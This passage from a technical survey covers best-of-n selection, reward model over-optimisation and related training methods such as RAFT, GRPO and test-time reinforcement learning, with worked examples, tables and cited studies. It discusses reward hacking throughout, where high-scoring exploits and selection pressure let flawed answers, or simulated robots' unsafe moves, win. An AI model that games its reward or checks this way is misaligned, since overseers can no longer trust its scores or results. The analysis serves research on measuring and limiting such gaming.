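This changes if the errors aren't normal. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is accurate except that a bug adds 1 to the scores of a random 1% of answers. The expected quality of the winner is 0.88 with a pool of 15, 0.70 with 175 and 0.90 with 1,000. A pool of 15 usually contains no affected answers, so the best answer wins. A pool of 175 usually contains one or two, and one of them wins even if its quality is low. A pool of 1,000 contains about ten, and the best of those wins.

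If the errors have a much heavier upper tail than quality, there is no such recovery. The winner of a very large pool is almost always the candidate with the largest error, so its expected quality falls back towards the generator's average. It can't fall below that average if error and quality are independent, because raising a candidate's quality never lowers its chance of winning.

### Systematic error

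Best-of-n can do worse than a random choice when bad candidates tend to get high scores. Suppose quality is again normally distributed and the score is exact, except that one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit. An exploit scores 10, but its quality is three standard deviations below the generator's average.

| Pool size | Chance that the pool contains an exploit | Expected score | Expected quality |
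|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.90 | 1.69 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.82 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | −3.00 |

As the pool grows, the expected score keeps rising, but expected quality peaks at a pool of about 70 and then collapses, so someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to stop enlarging the pool.

### When the same candidate gets different scores

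Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011) showed in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* that when a candidate's score varies between measurements, the choice of selection rule affects which candidate wins in the long run.

Die4 is an invented dice game in which the player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the results, but loses everything on rolling a 4. Each candidate is a threshold, the total at which the player stops. A low threshold gives a modest score fairly often, while a high one gives a large score or, more often, nothing.

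The researchers first ran evolution with only three thresholds, 10, 16 and 22. Threshold 10 took over when truncation kept the top half of the population, and 22 took over when it kept the top 10%. Choosing parents in proportion to their scores mostly favoured 16. Two-way tournaments also favoured 16, but the thresholds' shares of the population kept shifting.

They explained these results with a model of an infinite population without mutation. Under proportional selection, a candidate's share is multiplied in each generation by its average score divided by the population's average, so the candidate with the highest mean takes over. Truncation favours the candidate with the highest score at the cut-off. Keeping half the population selects for the median, and keeping a tenth selects for the score that a candidate reaches in one game out of ten. Among thresholds from 1 to 64, 17 and 18 have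 the best mean, 11 has the best median, and 42 has the best top-tenth score.

Tournament selection has no such target. In a two-way tournament, a threshold of 16 beats 10 in 53.5% of games, 22 beats 16 in 50.4%, and 10 beats 22 in 54.8%. Whichever threshold becomes common, another tends to beat it, so in the model each one's share of the population rises and falls in turn. If one candidate beat every other more than half the time, Goschin and colleagues would expect the population to settle on it.

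Strict truncation therefore favours risky strategies. The threshold that wins when only the top 10% survive does not give a player the highest average. Best-of-n keeps one candidate in n, so if each candidate gets one noisy score, a larger pool similarly favours candidates whose scores vary a lot.

### Early measurements on language models

Measuring over-optimisation takes many human judgments. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the humans with a reward model, a language model trained to score answers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores served as the measure of true quality. The paper then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences and selected answers by the proxies' scores.

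For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed the curve

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form using pools of up to 1,000, then tested it with pools of up to 60,000.

The gain declines slowly on this curve because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gain peaks at a pool of about 150 candidates, best-of-1,000 still has 95% of the peak gain and best-of-60,000 has 66%. The gain wouldn't reach zero until the pool had about 24 million candidates.

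Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, though its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. True quality eventually fell, so independent normal error can't have been the only error.

### Why best-of-n degrades as n grows

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a better rule. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the other part grows with the square root of n.

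The second part follows from the probability-ratio cap. Let ε² be the score's mean squared error over the generator's ordinary output. Selecting from a pool of n answers makes each answer at most n times as likely, so it multiplies the mean squared error by at most n. The typical (root-mean-square) error on the selected answer is therefore at most ε√n. If the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, it can rise to at most 0.2 with a pool of 16 and 0.5 with a pool of 100.

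Errors can come close to this limit when they are concentrated in a few answers. Suppose one answer in 100 is worthless but gets full marks, and all other scores are exact. The typical error is 0.1, but a pool of 100 contains at least one of these worthless answers 63% of the time, so the winner's expected error is 0.63.

A developer can balance the two parts by tuning n, but Huang and colleagues prove that this isn't always enough. In the worst cases, the shortfall of tuned best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible rule is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n does worse because it needs a large n to find good answers, but a large n also makes it more likely to select an exploit.

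In their experiments, whether selection improved accuracy depended on the reward model used for scoring. They had Phi-3-Mini, a small 2024 model, answer GSM8K problems, and selected each answer from 8,192 candidates. Compared with generating a single answer, selecting with the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% in relative terms, while selecting with the largest raised it by 13.1%.

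### Average quality and win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion, proving that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues measure average quality, while Sriraman and Block measure win rate, the chance that the selected output beats a single fresh draw from the generator.

Suppose the generator's answers all have a quality of about 1. One rule always returns an answer of quality 2. Another returns an answer of quality 1.5 90% of the time and one of quality 100 the other 10%. Both have a win rate of 100%, but their average qualities are 2 and 11.35. The worst cases for best-of-n under average quality depend on rare answers that are much better or worse than the rest, and these hardly affect the win rate.

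Sriraman and Block also define the score's error differently from Huang and colleagues, as the share of pairs that the score ranks wrongly. They argue that this suits reward models better, since developers train them on comparisons and the size of a score may mean little. When answers are either right or wrong, average quality and win rate are equivalent, and Huang and colleagues also find tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

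According to both papers, a pool can be too large. If the score misranks 1% of ordinary pairs, it can misrank up to 10% of pairs that include the winner of a pool of ten. With a pool of 100, that upper bound reaches 100%, so there is no guarantee that the score ranks any of the winner's pairs correctly.

Win rate is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a rule that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs loses at most one percentage point of win rate as a result. For a system that could cause serious harm, the result on average quality is therefore more relevant, provided the quality scale reflects how bad the harm is.

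### The argument for small pools

These results suggest a simple way to limit over-optimisation, which is to keep the pool small. The argument has three premises:

1. Without selection, the generator rarely produces harmful exploits.
2. Choosing from a pool of n makes an exploit at most n times as likely.
3. Selection happens only once.

It follows that if each of n draws is an exploit with probability p, the selected answer is an exploit with probability at most np.

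The first premise is often the weakest. Some flaws in a score favour features that are common in ordinary output, such as length or a confident tone. If 20% of a generator's answers are wrong but polished enough to outscore every correct one, a pool of eight contains at least one of them 83% of the time. The cap of eight times 20% offers no protection here because it comes to 160%, and no probability can exceed 100%.

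The second premise is a theorem, but it assumes a fixed generator, and training the model on its selected answers changes the generator. The premise also limits only how often exploits occur, so a very bad one could still cause unacceptable harm.

The third premise fails in many real systems. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that select repeatedly during one task. A model proposes several short movement sequences, a simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. It chooses again every five steps, up to 40 times per task.

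If each proposal has a one-in-10,000 chance of being an exploit, then in tasks with 40 choices, an exploit occurs in 0.4% of tasks without selection, up to 2% with pools of five, and up to 26% with pools of 75. Even these figures assume that earlier choices don't lead the robot into situations where exploits are more common.

The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator and counted cases in which the robot chose an unsafe movement that the simulator had predicted to be safe. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, the count rose from 95 with pools of five to 161 with pools of 75, far less than the fifteenfold increase the cap would allow. Part of the rise may come from the counting method, which excluded situations in which no proposal looked safe. Such situations are rarer with larger pools, so fewer were excluded. In this test, the robot considered only movements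 with no predicted violation, so a safety filter based on the same predictions couldn't have removed these cases.

Larger pools still helped on average. Across all 60 test cases, Khattar and colleagues compared single proposals with pools of 75.

| | One proposal | 75, faulty simulator | 75, perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

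The errors eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and about four-fifths of the possible reduction in violations. Measuring only completed tasks would therefore have missed most of the loss.

On some tasks, larger pools did worse. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with pools of five to 10% with pools of 75. But each rate comes from only ten attempts, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The researchers also picked out this task because it showed a strong effect.

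Small pools therefore protect against rare exploits in a single selection, but not against common flaws. When selection repeats, p must be much smaller for this protection to hold. A small pool also gives up some of the improvement that a larger one would bring when the score is good.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, described in the discussion of the cap, picks each candidate in the pool with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

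On the eight maths answers, soft best-of-n with λ = 0.5 has an average true quality of 5.3, compared with 3 for best-of-8 and 4.25 for a uniform choice. It still picks the overrated answer A 40% of the time, but often picks B, C or D instead.

Soft best-of-n is less useful when an exploit's score is far above the others. If A scored 30 instead of 9, soft best-of-n with the same λ would pick it almost every time. Truncation to the top half would still pick it only a quarter of the time, because truncation depends on the ranking of the scores and not on the gaps between them.

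Aminian and colleagues find that softening helps most when the score is poor. Khattar and colleagues tried several degrees of softness with pools of 75. The best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With noisy object positions, the gain was about one point. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so if the attempts were independent, the larger gains are only about one and a half standard errors. They also compared the settings on the same cases they used to report the results, which tends to overstate the best one's gain.

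Changing the relative weights of safety and progress raised safe completions to 43 out of 50 on one group of tasks with people nearby, compared with 34 for soft best-of-n with the original weights. But across all the held-out tasks, it barely changed the results for one type of simulator error and made them worse for another.

### A random pool size

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proposed best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with n set to the result.

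Averaging the fixed-pool density n·u^(n−1) over the random pool sizes gives the winner's score percentile u a density of

(μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)).

This is very close to an exponential curve, which gives the highest expected score for a given KL divergence when scores are uniform. Best-of-Poisson needs at most about 0.007 nats more KL divergence than that ideal to reach the same expected score. Sampling directly from the ideal distribution is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible answer.

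A random pool size also allows finer adjustment, since the average size can be a fraction such as 2.5. No outcome becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as in a single draw. But the rule doesn't prevent over-optimisation by itself. Khalaf and colleagues found that true quality under best-of-Poisson also rises and then falls as μ grows.

### Regularised selection

Regularised rules set the strength of selection separately from the number of draws. Huang and colleagues propose one that subtracts a threshold from each answer's score, sets negative results to zero, and divides by a constant β. The rule then multiplies the answer's original probability by the result. The program sets the threshold so that the new probabilities add up to one.

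If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. Answers below 0.8 are never selected, and an answer with a perfect score becomes ten times as likely. Drawing more candidates brings the program's output closer to this distribution but doesn't raise the limit of ten.

In the GSM8K experiment, this rule turned the 5.6% loss with the smallest reward model into a gain of 0.9%. With the largest reward model, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n. The comparison gave the new rule an advantage, because the researchers used the best β they found but kept best-of-n at 8,192 candidates.

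Sriraman and Block use a simpler form of regularisation, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 1/M of the candidates. They prove that its win-rate guarantee doesn't get worse as the pool grows, and that Huang and colleagues' rule can do arbitrarily worse on win rate. Because both methods need someone to choose a limit, they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common.

Another approach is to lower scores that may be too optimistic. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this pessimism to best-of-n without retraining the reward model. It also notes that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it.

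### Choosing n when true quality is expensive to measure

A developer doesn't need a new experiment for each pool size. One stored set of N candidates is enough to estimate the result for every smaller n. The candidate with the rth highest score wins a random pool of n if the pool includes it and none of the r − 1 candidates above it. The probability of this is

C(N − r, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each candidate's true quality by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected quality. The OpenAI researchers used an estimator of this kind for their curves.

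Applied to the eight maths answers, it gives the following:

| Pool size | Expected score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 5.61 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 5.73 |
| 4 | 8.20 | 5.36 |
| 6 | 8.71 | 4.21 |
| 8 | 9.00 | 3.00 |

The best pool size is three, and a pool of six is already slightly worse than a random choice. With only eight answers to one question, the result depends heavily on A, so a real calibration would need many questions.

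The formula also shows which candidates an expert needs to mark. With 1,000 stored candidates and n = 100, the 50 with the highest scores account for over 99% of the weight, so an expert could get a good estimate by marking only those. When n is 10, the same 50 account for only about 40%, so the expert would also have to mark a sample of the rest.

HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a one-time sample of answers with both scores and true quality ratings, which a slower, more accurate judge can supply. It converts the scores to percentiles and finds the n at which expected quality stops changing. It can also tune λ for soft best-of-n and μ for best-of-Poisson. In one test, where the score was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses, choosing λ this way raised expected quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n for pools of about 50 or more.

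HedgeTune relies on the theorem that expected quality has at most one peak or trough as n grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. The scoring bug described earlier is a counterexample, because expected quality rises to 0.88, falls to 0.70 and then rises to 0.90. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. When that is uncertain, estimating the whole curve is safer than looking for a single turning point.

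The amount of data used to train a reward model can also help in choosing n. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons would justify a pool about ten times as large. The gains they guarantee grow more slowly, and a cautious reading would allow a pool only about three times as large. In their tests with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, a formula based on this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The rule can be used to adjust n as the data grow, but it doesn't give an initial value for n.

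All these methods choose one setting for many questions. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know when over-optimisation begins for a particular question, so a pool size that is best on average can still be too large for some questions.

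## Finite selection inside training

The argument for small pools assumes that the generator stays fixed, but training changes it. A developer draws a pool of answers, picks winners with a finite selection rule, and adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The next pool comes from the adjusted model, so the probability-ratio cap applies to each round, relative to the model's new probabilities, and not to the whole run.

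### Training a model on its own best-of-n outputs

If a model learns to imitate its own best-of-n outputs perfectly and repeats the process for t rounds, the result is equivalent to one best-of-n^t selection from the starting model, by the compounding rule derived for tournaments. Ten rounds with pools of two can therefore make an output up to 1,024 times as likely, although each round at most doubles its probability.

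A model generates new outputs in every round, unlike a population that only copies its members, so an output too rare to appear in the first pool may be common by the tenth.

*BOND* (2024) uses this result to train with small pools. The model learns to imitate the better of two outputs from a copy of itself, called the anchor. After 1,000 training steps, the current model becomes the new anchor. When the anchor stayed fixed, the reward soon stopped rising, earliest with the smallest pools. With a moving anchor, the reward kept rising throughout the test with pools of two and four.

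Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues studied repeated training on outputs selected by soft best-of-n, with λ = 1 and pools of K outputs, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). Each round multiplies any output's probability by less than K, but they proved that a model trained only on the winners converges on the highest-reward outputs it could originally produce. The average of e^reward rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it keeps rising until all the outputs have the same reward.

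They also tested this on a model that generates small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and then trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, almost all the images became aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) attributes this kind of loss of variety to selecting by a single reward, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards.

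### What weakens the compounding

Real models imitate the winning outputs imperfectly. Suppose each winner is chosen from a pool of four, and each round moves the model's distribution only a tenth of the way towards the winners' distribution. Each round can then make an output at most 1.3 times as likely, and ten rounds can make it at most about 14 times as likely. With perfect imitation, the limit over ten rounds would be about a million times.

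Imperfect imitation can also raise an output's probability above the cap. The cap limits how often an output wins on average, but the model trains on a particular set of winners. If a very rare answer happens to win once and the model trains on it many times, its probability can rise by much more than a factor of n.

Fresh prompts also weaken the compounding, because the effect of selection accumulates fully only on prompts that return in every round. If each prompt appears once, a particular wrong answer to one question cannot become more common over successive rounds. A general habit, such as writing longer answers, still can if answers that show it are selected on many different prompts.

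Developers also often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Ideally, this training multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the total to one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was originally, which is about 148 times for β = 0.2. More rounds don't raise this limit. Ferbach and colleagues show that without a penalty, t rounds of their rule with very large pools give the same result as penalised training with β = 1/t. Five rounds correspond to β = 0.2 and ten to β = 0.1, where the limit is about 22,000 times.

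### Fine-tuning on the best samples

The simplest way to train a model on its best responses is rejection sampling, also called RAFT. The model writes n responses to each prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. The model then writes new responses, and the process repeats.

When the checker marks answers only as right or wrong, developers usually discard prompts for which no sampled answer is right. The cap set by the pool size then applies to how often a problem appears in the training data, not to how often its examples are correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. A pool of four attempts contains a correct solution 3.9% of the time, so a rule that must always return an answer is right at most 3.9% of the time. A rule that may return nothing can ensure that every training example for the problem is correct, which is a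 hundred times the model's own rate.

When training uses every correct response, easy problems supply most of the examples. *Aletheia* (2026), which studies the training of models that check code, reports a score of 51.2 after training on all correct responses and 67.2 after training on at most five per prompt. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting on easy prompts.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares RAFT with other training methods on mathematics, using four responses per prompt. RAFT++ adds a correction for changes in the model while it trains on a batch, and clipping, which limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability. The table gives average accuracy on three tests for two 2024 models.

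| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO, described next, also learns from the losing responses. Xiong and colleagues tuned each method for its best result, and GRPO's lead over RAFT++ was small. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but training only on winning responses quickly reduced the variety of the model's outputs, and GRPO eventually overtook it. They suggest that the loss of variety limited further exploration.

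### Reinforcement learning from small groups

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) became widely used after DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with it. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, and a checker gives each one a reward. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

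Suppose one response out of eight is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or 2.65, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. In general, a single success among G responses has an advantage of √(G − 1).

In a group of eight responses, no response can have an advantage above 2.65, whatever the rewards. If an exploit gets a reward of 1,000 and the other seven responses get 0, its advantage is still only 2.65. But this limits only a single update. If the exploit keeps appearing and outscoring the others, later updates keep making it more likely.

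*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, and ignoring clipping, an update moves the model towards the average successful response and away from the average failed one. If m of the G sampled responses succeed, the update is scaled by √(m(G − m))/G.

| Successes among 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
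| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight responses have the same reward, the group has no effect on the update, apart from any KL penalty. This happens often when a question is very hard or very easy. The next table gives the probability that every response in a group gets the same reward.

| Chance that a response is correct | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 32 |
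|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 92% | 73% |
| 5% | 91% | 66% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 82% | 43% | 3% |

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a training run in which the model learned nothing from 30 prompts. The model saw each prompt about 80 times, and once all its responses to a prompt got the same reward, that prompt stopped contributing to training, even if every response was unsafe. The model learned after the researchers increased the set to 1,000 prompts.

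Ignoring such groups can also help. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Reinforce, an older method. When they removed groups whose responses were all wrong or all right, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.4%, level with GRPO. They concluded that GRPO outperforms standard Reinforce mostly because it discards the all-wrong groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation makes little difference.

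### The effect of group size

Larger groups waste fewer responses because they are less likely to contain only successes or only failures. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) tests a method that lets robot-control models learn even from those groups. With 512 attempts per update, the method helped most with groups of 8 and made almost no difference with groups of 32.

Larger groups don't necessarily produce a better model. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a model trained to find items on computer screens scored an average of 63.4% with groups of 4, 63.3% with groups of 8 and 63.5% with groups of 32. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier paper in which groups of 2 matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning tests.

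Group size has a clearer effect on the speed of learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares groups of 4 to 32 on models with 7 billion parameters. Models trained with groups of 32 learned the most from a given number of questions, but used more compute per question. The best group size increased with the amount of compute available.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that each update in its tests changed the model's weights in only about two independent directions, whether the group had two responses or eight. Larger groups gave more accurate estimates of those directions, which sped up learning, but with diminishing returns.

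A small group makes each update noisier but does not cap how far the model can eventually move. A developer who reduces the group size G from 32 to 4 to limit over-optimisation may only slow it down.

### Majority answers as labels

GRPO needs a reward for each response, and a developer without an answer key can take one from a plurality vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this test-time reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

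1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. The program treats the most frequent answer as the correct one.
3. It keeps 32 of the responses and gives a reward of 1 to those that match this answer and 0 to the rest.
4. GRPO updates the model, and the process repeats with the new model.

Training uses the test questions but not their correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average accuracy on four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Its accuracy on GPQA fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

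The trained model can be more accurate than the majority vote that first supplied its labels. On problems from AMC, another mathematics contest, single answers from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model were over 20 percentage points more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. This is possible because the modal-answer limit assumes a fixed generator, whereas training on one question can change the model's most common answer to another.

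Some of the gain may have come from the model learning to finish its answers and stop, which has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut the average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on these problems to 71.2%.

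Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can work when the vote is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were scattered, so most of them didn't match the majority answer and correctly got a reward of 0.

The 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are, because the errors include the ones that matter most. If the majority answer is wrong, every response that gets a reward of 1 is wrong too. If that wrong answer makes up 16.6% of the group, each copy has an advantage of 2.24. The update then makes the wrong answer more likely and any correct answers in the group less likely.

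### Collapse onto confident wrong answers

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, with only two possible answers, a very large vote gives the wrong label if the model is right less than half the time. Repeated training compounds the effect of even a small vote. If the model imitates a vote over three answers perfectly, its accuracy p becomes 3p² − 2p³ after each round. In five rounds, an accuracy of 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and then 3%, while an accuracy of 60% rises to 97%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback, in which a wrong majority answer gains a larger share of the votes after each update. It also reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

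Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across three models and two tests, 21.6% of problems degraded, meaning that the model had been able to solve them but became less accurate on them. Only 0.7% were newly learned. The table gives the results on MATH-500.

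| Model | Degraded | Newly learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Average accuracy rose for every model, so the average did not show the losses on individual problems. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the gains to more consistent answers on problems the models could already solve. On problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer's share of the votes fell from about 58% early in training to almost zero by the final third. Performance on such problems rarely recovered.

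However, Llama can still answer some degraded problems correctly some of the time. Its final accuracy was 52.1%, so even if it became perfect on all the other problems, it would still have to answer the degraded ones correctly about 11% of the time on average.

### Search with and without weight updates

ThetaEvolve combines GRPO with evolutionary search. At each step, it picks 32 parent programs from a database of up to 10,000, and a language model writes 16 new versions of each. The system can treat each set of 16 as a GRPO group and use the scores to update the model.

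*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares runs of its system with and without weight updates on four mathematical problems, using models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average of the best scores from three runs. The longer searches had three times as many steps for the smaller model and about one and a half times as many for the larger one.

| Problem | Model | With updates | Without, same steps | Without, more steps |
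|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 1.5B | 2.3498 | 2.0265 | 2.0991 |
| Circle packing | 8B | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5B | 1.6412 | 1.6831 | 1.6766 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | 8B | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
| Hadamard matrix (higher is better) | 1.5B | 0.4808 | 0.3264 | 0.4920 |
| Hadamard matrix | 8B | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |
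| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 8B | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |

With the same number of steps, weight updates gave a better average in all seven comparisons. They also beat the longer searches in six. The exception was the smaller model on the Hadamard problem, although the best single run there used updates. Runs with weight updates use more compute for the same number of steps.

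Further tests suggest that the model learned something useful about improving programs. In a search without further updates, a model already trained on circle packing progressed faster than the original model, including on problems it hadn't trained on. Rewarding the model only for the correct output format gave an average of 1.6783 on the third autocorrelation inequality, no better than searching without updates.

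In the last test, the model trained on circle packing but always started from the initial program, and it did worse than a search with no weight updates. An excellent program is too rare to appear in a pool of first attempts, so the search has to build on earlier improvements. Weight updates helped when selection could also accumulate in the database.

### Limits per step and limits on total change

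Clipping, like pool size, limits optimisation pressure within each round. ThetaEvolve's clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% relative to the model that generated the current batch. The updated model generates the next batch, so the 28% is then measured from the new probability. Ten batches could raise a token's probability about twelvefold, and the probability of a whole answer could rise by much more because it is the product of many token probabilities.

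A KL penalty can limit either how fast a model drifts or how far it drifts in total, depending on which model it is measured against. The main method in *BOND* penalises distance from the moving anchor. A stronger penalty slowed the drift, but the KL divergence from the starting model still rose steadily. Penalising distance from the starting model limits the total drift. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a larger penalty kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model closer to its reference model, but raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.04 significantly reduced accuracy.

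Developers can also limit the number of rounds. If an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and must stay below 1%, its probability must rise less than 10,000-fold. With perfect imitation, this allows four rounds with pools of eight, or 13 rounds with pools of two.

Mixing in outputs from the starting model limits how much more likely any output can become, regardless of the number of rounds. Suppose one-sixth of each round's training data are winners from pools of four, and the rest come from the starting model. If an output is now at most c times as likely as it was at the start, it will be at most 5/6 + 4c/6 times as likely after the next round. Over repeated rounds, this bound rises towards 2.5 but never exceeds it.

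| Training method, pools of 4 | Cap after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only, perfect imitation | 4 | 1,024 | about 1 million | none |
| Winners only, one-tenth of the way per round | 1.3 | 3.7 | 14 | none |
| One-sixth winners, five-sixths original | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ferbach and colleagues proved the corresponding bound on KL divergence, which is 0.92 nats in this example. The bound requires winners to make up less than 1/K of the data. In their image experiment, winners made up a third of the mixed data. The classes stayed roughly balanced, while the reward rose and then levelled off. They generated 20 images for every one they selected, so this stability probably goes beyond what the theorem guarantees.

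Early stopping needs a warning sign that appears before test accuracy visibly drops. Lin and colleagues use the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer has changed since the previous step. It rises early in training, then falls as the votes settle, before the visible drop in accuracy. A low flip rate alone doesn't show whether the votes have settled on right or wrong answers. The researchers therefore also identify questions on which the votes were once split and one answer now dominates, and skip many of the updates on those questions.

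Compared with ordinary test-time reinforcement learning, this and two other changes together raised average accuracy on four tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. For Llama, the share of degraded problems fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

The training reward can't show when to stop training if the reward is wrong. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect reward. Developers therefore need a separate evaluation, such as questions with verified answers that weren't used in training. If they use it to choose the best of 20 saved versions of the model, that is also a best-of-20 selection, so they need another set of questions to measure the winner fairly.
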